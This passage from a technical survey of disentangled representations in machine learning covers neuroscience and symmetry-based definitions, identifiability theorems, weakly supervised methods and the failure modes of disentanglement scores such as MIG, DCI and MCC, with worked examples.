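Neuroscientists rarely find one neuron per variable, and their definition of disentanglement does not require it. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, call a representation disentangled if it encodes two variables along perpendicular directions, so that the code for one does not change with the other. They use a separate term, "aligned", for codes in which different groups of neurons encode different variables. In their main text, they use "abstract" and "disentangled" interchangeably.

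Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, adapt these definitions and distinguish "disentangled" from "abstract". For them, a disentangled code is perpendicular but may be curved, while an abstract code is linear as well as roughly perpendicular. They depart from this usage when they report their experiments, where they call a code abstract once a linear probe transfers and then check separately whether it is perpendicular.

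In their main result, Vafidis and colleagues extend Johnston and Fusi's work on multi-task training to networks that gather noisy evidence over time. The network receives a series of noisy, scrambled observations of a hidden point in a D-dimensional space and has to classify which side of each of several flat boundaries the point is on. They prove that if the network outputs the correct probabilities, and there are at least D boundaries that together span the space, its internal state must contain the best estimate of the point.

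The proof works backwards from the answers. The correct probability for one boundary is Φ(d√t/σ), where d is the signed distance from the average observation to the boundary, t is the number of observations, σ is the noise level and Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier. One can therefore calculate the distance from the probability, and D such distances fix a point in D dimensions. The proof needs the noise because without it every answer would be a plain yes or no and would carry no information about distance. The network's S-shaped output function closely resembles Φ, so inverting Φ nearly undoes it, and the estimate of the point is approximately a weighted sum of the activations. If the boundaries are random and there are far more than D of them, the directions for the D variables also become perpendicular.

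In the experiments, probes were trained to predict the point's coordinates in three quadrants of a two-dimensional space and tested in the fourth. For recurrent networks, which update their state at each time step, the probes explained a median of 96% of the variance in the fourth quadrant, compared with 97% when training covered all four. The angle between the directions for the two variables approached 90 degrees only when there were many more tasks than variables. In a small one-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the angle approached 90 degrees even with equal numbers of tasks and variables. Individual units in both types of network responded to both variables.

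The theorem shows only that a correct linear readout exists, which is less than these tests measure. The running example has such a readout at every k. At k = 1, the readouts for shape and colour are also perpendicular, yet a shape probe trained on red inputs is at chance on blue ones. Perpendicular readouts therefore don't show that the code for shape is unaffected by colour, which is what Ostojic and Fusi require. The fourth-quadrant test does detect the problem, because at k = 1 the smallest-weight linear probe that exactly fits the other three points predicts +1/3 for the blue circle, whose true shape value is −1.

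### Turning the square by 45 degrees

Take the flat square with shape on one unit and colour on the other, and rotate it by 45 degrees. The two units now compute (s − c)/√2 and (s + c)/√2:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 0 | 1.41 |
| Blue square | 1.41 | 0 |
| Red circle | −1.41 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | −1.41 |

Any change of shape or colour alters both units, so the code fails the unit definition. It passes the definition from Higgins and colleagues, which explicitly allows subspaces that are not aligned with the units. It also passes the remaining definition, because a rotation keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular.

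Whether alignment with single neurons matters depends on what the representation is used for. Vafidis and colleagues see nothing special about single neurons, since a linear readout can recover the factors from any rotation, and they warn that unit-by-unit scores may miss disentanglement in networks that generalise well. But editing an image by adjusting one number at a time requires alignment. Ostojic and Fusi cite work suggesting that alignment also has a computational role within the network, particularly when activity can't be negative and uses energy.

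If the square is skewed instead of rotated, it satisfies the symmetry definition but not the perpendicular one. Suppose the vector for colour is b + 0.3a, which is 73 degrees from the vector for shape. Each swap still acts only on its own line, but the lines are not perpendicular. So for two factors that vary freely, each definition is weaker than the one before. An informative code with a separate unit for each factor is also perpendicular, and a perpendicular code also has separate subspaces, but the converse is false in both cases.

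### Orientation in three dimensions

Under the symmetry definition, a disentangled code can't give each of an object's three orientation angles its own unit, even if the dataset's designer describes orientation that way. In a direct product, changes from different subgroups give the same result in either order, but rotations about x, y and z don't. For example, a quarter turn about x followed by a quarter turn about y moves an arrow pointing along z to −y, while the same turns in the opposite order move it to x. A disentangled code must therefore keep orientation together in one subspace, though it can still separate orientation from colour.

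Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, obtained this arrangement in a trained network. The network was trained on pictures of a teapot, with no prior information about the group, and learned the effects of eight actions: turns of 72 degrees in either direction about each of three axes, and steps forwards or backwards through five background colours. It represented all the rotations in one three-dimensional block, separate from colour.

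The other two definitions take the list of factors as given, so they allow three separate angles. A code could put each angle on its own unit and satisfy both definitions. But turning the object about a fixed axis would usually change several angles at once, so the three units would not correspond to three independent ways to turn the object.

### Factors that go together in the world

Suppose that 90% of squares are red and 90% of circles are blue, with equal numbers of each shape. The correlation between shape and colour is then 0.8, and a code with one unit for each has two strongly correlated units. The unit definition requires independent factors, so it fits this case poorly. Training methods that reward independence can also favour the wrong code. One variant of the variational autoencoder, DIP-VAE, penalises correlation between units. Rotating the code by 45 degrees removes this correlation,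 although each unit then mixes shape with colour. Another variant, FactorVAE, penalises every kind of statistical dependence between units, which is also slightly lower in the rotated code (0.47 bits against 0.53).

Factors are sometimes correlated because one causes another. Wang and colleagues describe pictures of a pendulum, a light and a shadow, in which the pendulum's angle and the light's position determine the shadow's length and position. Methods for causal disentanglement drop the assumption that factors are independent and learn a model of how they affect each other. Under the symmetry definition, the pendulum and the light can be separate factors, but the shadow can't be a third, because it can't change while the other two stay fixed.

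The symmetry definition depends on what each change does, not on how often each combination occurs, but it requires every combination to be possible. If blue squares can't exist, swapping a red square's colour to blue has no valid result. The perpendicular definition is also unaffected by correlation. Vafidis and colleagues correlated the two hidden variables while training their networks, then tested the probe evenly over the whole space. Performance stayed high up to a correlation of 0.97 and fell sharply only when the correlation was perfect.

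### Factors that depend on the observer

A group can often be split into factors in more than one way. In the grid world, position can be one factor or two, horizontal and vertical. A code with one subspace for position and another for colour is disentangled if position is one factor, but if it is two, the position subspace must also divide into a horizontal and a vertical part. Higgins and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, since different tasks need different levels of detail.

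Other splits are less desirable. A circle of six hues can be split into a cycle of two and a cycle of three, because a hue's number is determined by its remainders after division by 2 and by 3. (Higgins and colleagues use a cycle of four as their example, which can't be split this way.) In the running example, the group can also be split into "swap both" and "swap colour". Swapping both leaves the product s·c unchanged, and swapping colour leaves s unchanged, so the factors are shape and whether the input belongs with the red squares and blue circles. A code with one unit for each of these factors is perfectly disentangled with respect to this split, but has no separate part for colour.

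The definition gives no basis for preferring one split to another. Higgins and colleagues assume that the structure of the world makes some splits natural. They leave finding them to future work, but suggest that an agent could discover them by acting and noticing what stays the same. Under the other definitions, someone makes the same choice earlier, when writing down the factors of a dataset or the variables of an experiment.

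### Why still images are not enough

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues argue that an agent can't learn a representation that meets the symmetry definition from still images alone. Suppose an object's colour cycles through red, green, blue and yellow in one world, and through red, blue, green and yellow in another. Photographs from the two worlds could be identical, but one step from red leads to green in the first and to blue in the second. The corresponding change in the representation must therefore differ too, and the agent can't tell from the photographs which change is right.

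The argument requires records of transitions, each made up of an observation, the action taken and the next observation. "Interaction" overstates this requirement, because the learner can use transitions that someone else recorded. The argument also excludes actions that can't be undone, such as eating an object, because they don't belong to a group.

The researchers tested the idea on a disc that moves around a wrap-around plane. A variational autoencoder trained on still images learned the disc's two coordinates but not that the edges join, and when it had four units it left two unused. A second version, trained on transitions, also had to predict each next code by multiplying the current one by a matrix for the action. It had a separate two-dimensional block for each axis built in, and it learned the two circular coordinates almost exactly. When the researchers removed that constraint,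 the code was still linear and preserved the group structure but mixed the two axes, so transitions are necessary but not sufficient for this kind of disentanglement.

Quessard and colleagues made the point more clearly by replacing the pictures with arbitrary labels, one for each position, so that neighbouring positions no longer looked alike. Methods that learned from single observations found no structure, while a network trained on transitions still recovered the two joined cycles. To separate the axes, they penalised actions that rotated the code in more than one plane. Learning the right code may not require labels for every action. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues, 2022) reports that most standard variational autoencoder methods fail to learn linear symmetry-based codes, but that methods designed for the purpose succeed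 with limited information about the transformations.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tried only one task, identifying which action had taken place from two successive codes, and the practical benefit of disentanglement there was small. Disentangled codes helped when there was little data or the classifier was simple, but every code reached 100% accuracy with enough data and a complex enough classifier.

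### An attempt to unify the definitions

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, look for what the definitions share. Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes objects through the maps between them, and the shared idea they identify is the product, a whole made of parts that can each be extracted. They conclude that disentanglement should mean modularity together with explicitness, and they use small counterexamples to show why it needs both:

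- A constant code is modular, since no part of it depends on the wrong factor, but it is useless.
- A rotated code is explicit, since the factors can be recovered from it, but each part mixes them.
- A code that stores a complete copy of all the factors in every part lets a decoder read each factor from its own part, but no part is specific to one factor.

They also prove that if a code is modular and explicit, each factor can be recovered from its own part of the code alone. A task that needs only shape can then ignore the rest of the code.

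The symmetry definition is the same modularity condition, applied to maps that respect a group's action. It has no counterpart to explicitness, so a constant code satisfies it. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues had also noticed this. Zhang and Sugiyama fix it by requiring that different changes to the world have different effects on the code.

One disagreement remains, over how the code is divided into parts. The rotated square fails Zhang and Sugiyama's definition because they assume that the division is known in advance, but it passes the definition of Higgins and colleagues, who allow any division into subspaces. Perpendicularity doesn't matter, because a product of sets has no angles. The analysis also shows a weakness in definitions based on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. These definitions assume that the factors keep the same distribution,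 but the distribution in use may differ from the one in training.

### Disentangled without being abstract, and the reverse

A code is abstract if a rule learned in one context works in another, so it can be abstract without being disentangled, or the reverse, under any of the definitions of disentanglement. The table compares seven codes. The perpendicular column follows Ostojic and Fusi's wording, which requires that the code for one factor not change with the other.

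| Code | Unit or block per factor | Symmetry | Perpendicular | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat square aligned with the units | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flat square turned by 45 degrees | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skewed square, colour vector b + 0.3a | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Skewed square, colour vector a + b | No | Yes | No | Parallel, but the shape probe fails |
| Buckled square, k = 0.5 | No | No | No | Partly: the probe transfers, cosine 0.6 |
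| One circle per position in the grid world | Yes, in blocks of two | Yes | Yes | Across the other position only |
| Constant code | No | Yes | No | No |

The buckled square is the clearest case of abstraction without disentanglement. Its shape probe transfers, but the interaction term depends on both factors, so no division of the representation into subspaces can separate the two.

Conversely, a code that satisfies the symmetry definition is a sum of one vector per factor, so each concept's direction stays parallel when the other factors change. But parallel directions don't guarantee transfer. With the colour vector a + b, each swap has its own subspace, but the shape probe still fails on blue inputs.

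The circle code fails for a different reason. A step to the right has the same effect on the code in every row of the grid, so horizontal position is abstract with respect to vertical position. But halfway around the circle, the same step moves the code in the opposite direction. A linear probe trained to predict position on one part of the circle would make errors on the rest. For this reason, Vafidis and colleagues do not classify the brain's doughnut-shaped code for an animal's location as abstract.

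## When data alone can settle which factors are the right ones

Most definitions of disentanglement assume a given list of factors. When nobody has supplied one, as with photographs, a method for finding "the true factors" has to infer them from the data. This can work only if the data rule out every other candidate list.

Statisticians call this property identifiability. Think of a recipe that specifies how often each combination of factor values occurs and how a combination becomes an input. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, call a family of recipes identifiable if two recipes that give the same distribution of inputs must be the same recipe. If θ is a recipe and p_θ(x) is the distribution of inputs it produces, this means that

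p_θ(x) = p_θ′(x) for every x implies θ = θ′.

This is very hard to achieve, so researchers usually accept some remaining ambiguity. The mildest kind leaves only the order and signs of the factors unknown. A wider kind also leaves the scale of each factor unknown. An even wider kind allows an unknown linear map, which can mix all the factors together. A code that matches the true factors up to a linear map may fail the unit definition, as the square turned by 45 degrees does, but a linear probe can still recover every factor from it.

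### Why single inputs are not enough

Suppose that pictures vary in size z₁ and brightness z₂, which are independent and follow standard normal distributions. Now define

v₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and v₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The variables v₁ and v₂ are also independent standard normals, because rotation doesn't change the joint distribution of z₁ and z₂. A second recipe can therefore draw values for v₁ and v₂, which are mixtures of size and brightness, rotate them back into a size and a brightness, and produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. A code with one unit for size and one for brightness is disentangled under the original recipe but entangled under the second, and no amount of data can show which recipe is right.

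Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the same problem affects any two or more independent continuous factors. Infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution of the factors unchanged but make every new factor depend on every old one. To construct such a map, they replace each factor's value with its percentile, convert the percentile to the matching value of a normal distribution, rotate, and then reverse the two conversions. For example, if two factors are each uniform between 0 and 1, the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) on the normal scale, (0.91, 0.91) after a 45-degree turn, and (0.82, 0.82) back on the original scale. The point (0.5, 0.5) doesn't move, so raising one old factor from 0.5 to 0.9 raises both new ones from 0.5 to 0.82.

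Similar results were already known in independent component analysis (ICA), which studies how to recover independent sources from their mixtures. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear mixing generally makes the sources unidentifiable.

The theorem does not cover the four-input example, because shape and colour are not continuous there. Suppose 70% of inputs are squares and, independently, 60% are red. Red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles then make up 42%, 28%, 18% and 12% of the data. To test whether two yes-or-no factors are independent, pair each input with the one that differs from it in both factors, and check that the two pairs' frequencies have the same product. Only one way of pairing the inputs passes, since 42 × 12 = 28 × 18, so these frequencies identify shape and colour. If all four inputs are equally common, every pairing passes. Shape is then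 also independent of "match" (whether an input is a red square or blue circle), so the frequencies can't show whether colour or match is the right second factor. Even with unequal frequencies, the conclusion depends on knowing that there are exactly two factors, each with two values, and that they are independent.

### An experiment with 12,000 models

The theorem applies to methods such as the β-VAE, which trains an encoder q and a decoder p to maximise

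E[log p(x|z)] − β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where z is now the code for the input x. The two terms are the reconstruction error, with its sign reversed, and the divergence from independent standard normal units, p(z), as described earlier. Neither refers to the true factors. If we rotate the codes and build the reverse rotation into the decoder, both terms keep their values. In practice, the encoder usually outputs just a mean and a variance for each unit, and a rotated code may not fit that format. Any preference for particular axes then comes from this restriction on the encoder.

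To test such methods, Locatello and colleagues trained the β-VAE and five related methods on seven sets of simple images. For each method and image set, they used six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds each, producing more than 12,000 models, all with the same architecture and ten-unit codes. They scored each model's disentanglement against the known factors. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, differences between seeds were large enough for a model with a bad setting to outscore one with a good setting.

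This matters more because users cannot reliably recognise a good run without labels. Reconstruction error and other label-free quantities did not consistently track the scores. The researchers also tested whether a method and penalty strength chosen by their score on one dataset would work well again. With a new seed on the same dataset, the chosen settings matched or beat a random model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the models were also judged by a different score.

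As the penalty grew, the units became less correlated in codes sampled from the encoder's distribution, which was close to the methods' immediate aim. But people normally use the mean of that distribution as the representation, and for most of the methods the units of the mean became more correlated.

In this experiment, the built-in preferences of these popular methods did not reliably lead to the right axes, even on images far simpler than photographs. The experiment covers one architecture and a fixed range of settings, so it doesn't show that unsupervised disentanglement always fails.

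### Extra observations that break the tie

The rotated recipe fails if the data contain something that distinguishes the axes. Khemakhem and colleagues use an auxiliary variable observed with each input, such as the time segment of a recording. They assume the factors are independent within each segment but their distributions change between segments. Suppose size and brightness both have variance 1 in one segment, while in a second segment size has variance 4 and brightness still has variance 1. In the second segment, v₁ and v₂ have a correlation of 0.6, so they cannot be the factors.

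If the mean and variance of five factors both change between segments, the theorem requires 11 sufficiently different segments to identify the factors up to order and separate rescaling. But if the factors are Gaussian and only their means change, v₁ and v₂ stay independent in every segment, so the ambiguity remains. In simulations with five factors and 40 segments, the researchers' method recovered the factors with an average correlation above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder, a β-VAE and a third method failed. The researchers later found an error in their proof for discrete observations and withdrew that part of the claim.

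Class labels are often unsuitable as auxiliary variables. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) points out that people usually assign labels based on the factors. Conditioning on such a label does not make the factors independent, and can even make independent factors dependent. For example, if "prominent" means large or bright, every small object with that label is bright.

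Another option is to use pairs of inputs that share some factors. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, analysed when matched pairs and other kinds of partial labelling guarantee disentanglement. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, then proved that knowing how many factors differ within each pair is enough, without knowing which ones. If two pictures differ in size but not in brightness, v₁ and v₂ both change, so anyone who knows that exactly one factor changes can reject v₁ and v₂. The pairs must also vary in which factors they share, because no pair could separate two factors that always changed together.

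The researchers' practical method doesn't require knowing how many factors changed. For each pair, it compares the two codes unit by unit and makes them share the units that differ least. On five datasets, it consistently outperformed unsupervised methods, and reconstruction error became useful for choosing which models to keep. But the researchers made the pairs by resampling entries in the known list of factors, so the shared factors were the right ones by construction. They acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions may not hold in practice.

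Video supplies pairs without this preparation. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (Klindt, Schott and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each factor changes independently between frames, and that a change of size Δ has a probability density proportional to exp(−λ|Δ|^α), with α below 2. Most changes are then tiny, and a few are large. At α = 2 the changes would be Gaussian, and rotating the axes would leave their distribution the same. At α = 1, the total exponent for a step of length 1 is −λ along one axis but −1.41λ diagonally between two axes, so diagonal steps are less likely. A model with rotated axes would therefore predict the wrong distribution of steps. If the model has the correct α and λ, matching the distribution identifies the factors up to order and sign.

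Klindt and colleagues checked the assumption on more than 300,000 frame-to-frame changes in object position and size, taken from YouTube and driving videos. The changes were very sparse, with a best fit near α = 0.5, but they were not independent, since movement typically changed an object's position and apparent size together. Sparse changes in horizontal and vertical position, measured separately, also don't establish that those are the right axes. If objects jumped equally often in every direction, both measurements would still show many tiny changes and a few large ones, but so would measurements along any rotated axes.

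### Limits on how concepts interact

The assumptions so far concern how factors vary. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2025) instead restrict the generator, the function that turns factor values into an input. They treat a concept, such as one object in a scene, as a group of variables, and assume that parts of one concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, moving only the front half of a car destroys the car, but moving the whole car leaves the street intact.

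They define the complexity of an interaction by the derivatives of each pixel's value:

- At order 0, no pixel responds to both variables.
- At order 1, a pixel can respond to both, but changing one variable does not alter its response to the other. The mixed second derivative is zero.
- At order 2, changing one variable can alter the pixel's response to the other, but only at a constant rate. All third derivatives that involve both variables are zero.

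The principle holds if, for some n, variables from different concepts interact at order n at most, while splitting any concept in two leaves an interaction above order n between its parts. Suppose a model spreads one car over two groups of units. To reproduce the pictures, its decoder needs an interaction above order n between those groups. If the decoder allows only interactions up to order n between groups, the model can fit the data only by keeping the car in one group. Brady and colleagues prove this for n = 0, 1 and 2, under further technical conditions. The result identifies whole concepts but leaves the variables within each one ambiguous.

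The condition suits separate objects better than shape and colour. Suppose a pixel's value is colour multiplied by a mask that depends on shape. Order 2 requires the mask to change linearly with the shape variable, but the outlines of real objects rarely change so simply.

The experiments tested only objects. The researchers trained an autoencoder with the usual variational penalty and a new one that discouraged each pixel from drawing on several groups. One score measured how far each pixel depended on a single group. It rose from 57% with neither penalty to 95% with both on simple sprites, and from 55% to 84% on scenes with shadows and reflections. But the usual penalty alone raised it to 93% and 80%, so the new penalty contributed little of the improvement.

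### Do ordinary classifiers identify factors?

People don't usually train networks with any of these methods. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that an ordinary classifier can also recover the factors, up to a linear map, if the data have a particular clustered form. In this form, each input's factor values are a point z on a sphere. Each class c has a central direction v_c, and its points cluster around that direction with density proportional to exp(κ⟨v_c, z⟩), where κ sets how tight the cluster is and the angle brackets denote a dot product.

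Like Vafidis and colleagues' proof, the argument starts from the correct answers and infers what the representation must be. For two equally common classes a and c, the true log-odds are κ⟨v_c − v_a, z⟩, which is linear in the factors z. The classifier's log-odds are a weighted sum of its last hidden layer's activations, and at the minimum of the training loss they must equal the true log-odds. If there are enough classes and their vectors v point in sufficiently varied directions, these equations imply that the activations are a linear function of z. The same reasoning applies to a self-supervised method that gives every training image its own label and learns to recognise altered versions of it.

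In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, a linear map from the activations explained 99.8% of the variance in the factors. This fell to 82% with 20 factors, and to 66% with five factors and much tighter clusters. The theorem assumes a perfect optimum and unlimited data, so these drops don't contradict it, but they show how far a trained network can fall short of the guarantee.

Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify the objects in standard disentanglement datasets, then used linear probes to read other factors. On 3dshapes, the correlation between the probe's prediction and the object's true size was 0.99, compared with 0.21 for a probe on the raw pixels. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because 3dshapes has only four shapes, too few to determine all the other factors, and a classifier that discarded size could still name every shape. In two photo classifiers,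 probes could read most human-annotated attributes significantly better than chance. This result is much weaker than recovering the factors, and some attributes, such as "darker", were also readable from the raw images or an untrained network.

In *Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations*, Markham, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) extend an existing encoder and decoder with a module that learns separate concepts. They prove an identifiability result for data in which someone has intervened on the concepts. Their method can start from a pretrained network, but it requires information about interventions, which ordinary training data lack.

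### What helpful biases can and cannot settle

The impossibility theorem concerns arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* notes that it ignores structure that real data may have, and that some models may naturally find the right factors. For example, a network that favours simple functions would find them if every alternative needed a more complicated decoder. Unsupervised disentanglement therefore remains possible in practice. But a preference for simplicity helps little in the Gaussian case, because the alternative needs only one extra rotation, which a single linear layer can absorb.

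A bias helps only if it matches the world, and single inputs can't show whether it does, because both recipes fit them equally well. Similarity between networks can't show it either, because networks that share a mistaken bias could learn representations that match perfectly. Reizinger and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained models often learn representations related by a linear map, but they point out that this compares the representations with each other, not with the true factors.

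Some assumptions can be partly checked. For example, if no set of axes makes the factors independent in every time segment, Khemakhem and colleagues' assumption is false for those data. Finding such axes is weaker evidence, because a different process with dependent factors could also have generated the data.

Even when the assumptions hold, the answer depends on which changes the data contain. In the four-input example, suppose each pair of inputs differs either in colour alone or in both shape and colour. Changing colour alone alters match but not shape, and changing both alters shape but not match. A method that assumes one factor changes per pair would therefore return shape and match. If each pair instead differed in shape alone or colour alone, the same method would return shape and colour, even though the four inputs are the same.

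## Scores for disentanglement and the errors they make

Datasets such as 3dshapes include the true factor values for every image, so researchers can compare a network's representation with them. Disentanglement scores reduce this comparison to a few numbers, usually between 0 and 1. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) sorts the scores into three families: those that hold factors fixed, those that measure shared information and those that train probes.

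### One score from each family

The FactorVAE score, which Kim and Mnih (2018) introduced in *Disentangling by Factorising*, holds one factor fixed at a time:

1. Choose a factor, such as shape, and draw a batch of inputs that share one value of it while the other factors vary at random.
2. Divide each unit's activations by that unit's standard deviation over the whole dataset, and find the unit that varies least within the batch.
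3. Record which unit and which factor it was, and repeat for many batches.
4. Match each unit to the factor it occurred with most often. The score is the accuracy of this rule at naming the fixed factor.

Kim and Mnih wanted to replace an earlier test that trained a linear classifier on differences between codes. A network that encoded position and size but ignored orientation scored 100% on that test. The classifier could identify orientation by elimination, because orientation had to be the fixed factor whenever none of the units for position and size stayed constant.

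Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the Mutual Information Gap, or MIG. For K factors v₁ to v_K, it is

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z_first; vₖ) − I(z_second; vₖ)] / H(vₖ),

where I is mutual information, H(vₖ) is the entropy of the factor, and z_first and z_second are the two units that reveal most about it. A factor contributes 1 if one unit determines it and no other unit reveals anything about it.

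DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, train a probe for each factor and record how important unit i is for predicting factor j, as a number Rᵢⱼ. For a linear probe, this is the absolute size of the weight. With K factors and L units, the scores are:

- **Disentanglement:** Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ is Rᵢⱼ divided by the total for unit i. The overall D averages over units, weighted by their importance.
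- **Completeness:** Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log_L Qᵢⱼ, where Qᵢⱼ is Rᵢⱼ divided by the total for factor j. The overall C averages over factors.
- **Informativeness:** the probe's prediction error, which later versions subtract from 1 so that higher is better.

D is 1 if each unit matters for only one factor, and C is 1 if each factor needs only one unit.

### The running example, rotated

When the flat square (k = 0) has shape on unit 1 and colour on unit 2, each probe uses one unit, so R is the identity matrix and D = C = 1. After a 45-degree rotation, shape is (unit 1 + unit 2)/√2 and colour is (unit 2 − unit 1)/√2. All four weights have the same size, so normalising the importances for each factor to sum to 1 makes every entry of R one half. Then D = 1 + 2 × ½ × log₂ ½ = 0, and C is also 0, although a linear probe still reads both factors without error.

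Smaller rotations separate the scores from one another:

| Rotation | 0° | 10° | 30° | 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DCI, D and C | 1 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0 |
| FactorVAE score | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% (chance) |
| MIG, two bins per unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| MIG, fine bins | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The FactorVAE score stays perfect up to 45 degrees because it depends only on which unit varies least. At 30 degrees, fixing shape leaves unit 1 with a quarter of its variance and unit 2 with three quarters, so unit 1 varies least every time. Carbonneau and colleagues also found that tests that fix factors kept giving high scores when eight factors were each mixed into two units.

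MIG depends on how the evaluator estimates mutual information, usually by sorting activations into bins. After a 10-degree rotation, unit 1 gives information only about shape if there are two bins, positive and negative. With bins fine enough to separate each unit's four activations, either unit determines both shape and colour completely, so the gap is zero. Noise would blur the differences between activations, so real codes fall somewhere between these two cases.

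All three scores therefore measure disentanglement under the unit definition, not the symmetry or perpendicular one. Chen and colleagues designed MIG to penalise such rotations, but Carbonneau and colleagues think a score should tolerate them. Eastwood and Williams concede that D and C are not valid when the data determine the factors only up to a rotation, as in the Gaussian case described earlier.

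The scores also differ when a block of units encodes one factor. When Carbonneau and colleagues stored each angle as a sine and a cosine, MIG was 0 because two units shared each factor, but D was 1 with a random forest (a probe that averages many decision trees). MIG can also be 1 when one unit holds both factors. With fine bins, this happens if unit 1 stores 2s + c and unit 2 is constant. C is also 1 in this case, while D is close to 0.

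None of the three scores detects the interaction term. If a, b and n are on three separate units and k = 1, the third unit's activation is s·c. This carries no information about shape alone or colour alone, so it doesn't affect MIG. A linear probe gives the unit no weight, so DCI counts it as unused. The unit also varies fully whichever factor is fixed, so the remaining score misses it too. The tetrahedron therefore gets the maximum on all three scores, although its encoding of shape is not abstract.

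### Testing the scores on codes built by hand

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested such scores in *Who Guards the Guardians?*. They generated factor values and computed the codes from them with chosen formulas, without training a network, so any error had to come from the scoring method. Most experiments used five factors, 1,000 inputs and five random seeds.

They concentrated on D and two scores that are common in work on identifiability. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs each factor with a different unit to maximize the average absolute correlation. R² is the share of the factors' variance that a probe can predict. The researchers reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025, of which 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI.

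The experiments varied the data and the encoder. Factors in the data could be independent, correlated, or determined by other factors. The researchers' example is an electrical circuit with four factors, only two of which can vary freely, because temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance together determine voltage. The encoder could give each factor its own unit, with or without a nonlinear distortion, or mix the factors linearly. It could also have too few units or more units than factors, or output random numbers.

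| Score | Too high (false positives) | Too low (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | Linear mixtures of correlated factors (up to 0.97); one factor kept out of ten (1.0); random codes with few inputs (0.83) | Factors spread over several nonlinear units (about 0.85 with two units per factor, 0.65 with ten) |
| D | Codes that omit factors (1 in the proof); linear mixtures over many units (about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor, 0.80 with ten); random codes, moderately | Linear mixtures that keep all the information (near 0); perfect codes when one factor is a function of another; codes that omit a factor fixed by two others |
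| R² | Linear mixtures, if the aim is one unit per factor | Codes that omit a factor fixed by two others; some nonlinear codes with extra units that combine factors |
| MIG | Random codes | Perfect codes for correlated factors (about 0.8 with no correlation, 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99) |

The effect of correlation on MCC follows from a short calculation. Suppose one unit stores shape plus ε times colour, another stores colour plus ε times shape, and the factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ. Each unit's correlation with its main factor is

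(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

With ε = 0.5, this is 0.89 for independent factors. It rises to 0.98 at ρ = 0.8, the correlation in the earlier example where 90% of squares are red, even though the code is just as mixed. Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1, so a high MCC on correlated data is poor evidence that each factor has its own unit.

They also prove that factors a network never encodes do not lower D or C. If the factors are independent and each one the network keeps has its own unit, both scores approach 1 as the number of inputs grows, however many factors are missing. Missing factors lower only the informativeness score. No unit helps to predict a missing factor, so the factor's importances are near zero and it contributes almost nothing to the weighted averages that give D and C.

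This result depends on details that differ between versions of DCI. If a code has a single unit that stores shape and omits colour, the raw importances are 1 for shape and about 0 for colour, so D is about 1. But if the evaluator rescales each factor's importances to sum to 1, the tiny chance weight for colour also becomes 1, and D falls to 0. This may be why Joshi and colleagues say in one place that D stayed perfect in their experiment after nine of ten factors were lost, and in another that it declined steadily. Their proof for C also weights factors by importance, whereas a plain average would still count the missing factors.

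D can also be too low when the code is perfect. Suppose the second factor is the cube of the first, and each factor is encoded in its own unit. A nonlinear probe can predict either factor from either unit, so it may spread importance over both units, which lowers D. A linear probe avoids this problem because each factor is an exact multiple of its own unit.

A random code with more units has more chances to match a factor well. With m units and n inputs, the best of m chance correlations is roughly √(2 ln m / n). Joshi and colleagues warn against using MCC when m/n exceeds 0.1, and report a score of 0.83 for pure noise at a ratio of 0.5. The formula gives 0.48 for that case, which has ten units and only 20 inputs. With 4,096 units and 410 inputs, the ratio is much higher, at 10, but the formula gives only 0.20. The ratio is therefore a crude guide, and it is safer to score a random code with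 the same numbers of units, factors and inputs for comparison.

The study did not cover discrete factors, encoders with random outputs, or how often trained networks produce these problem cases.

### Explicitness and size

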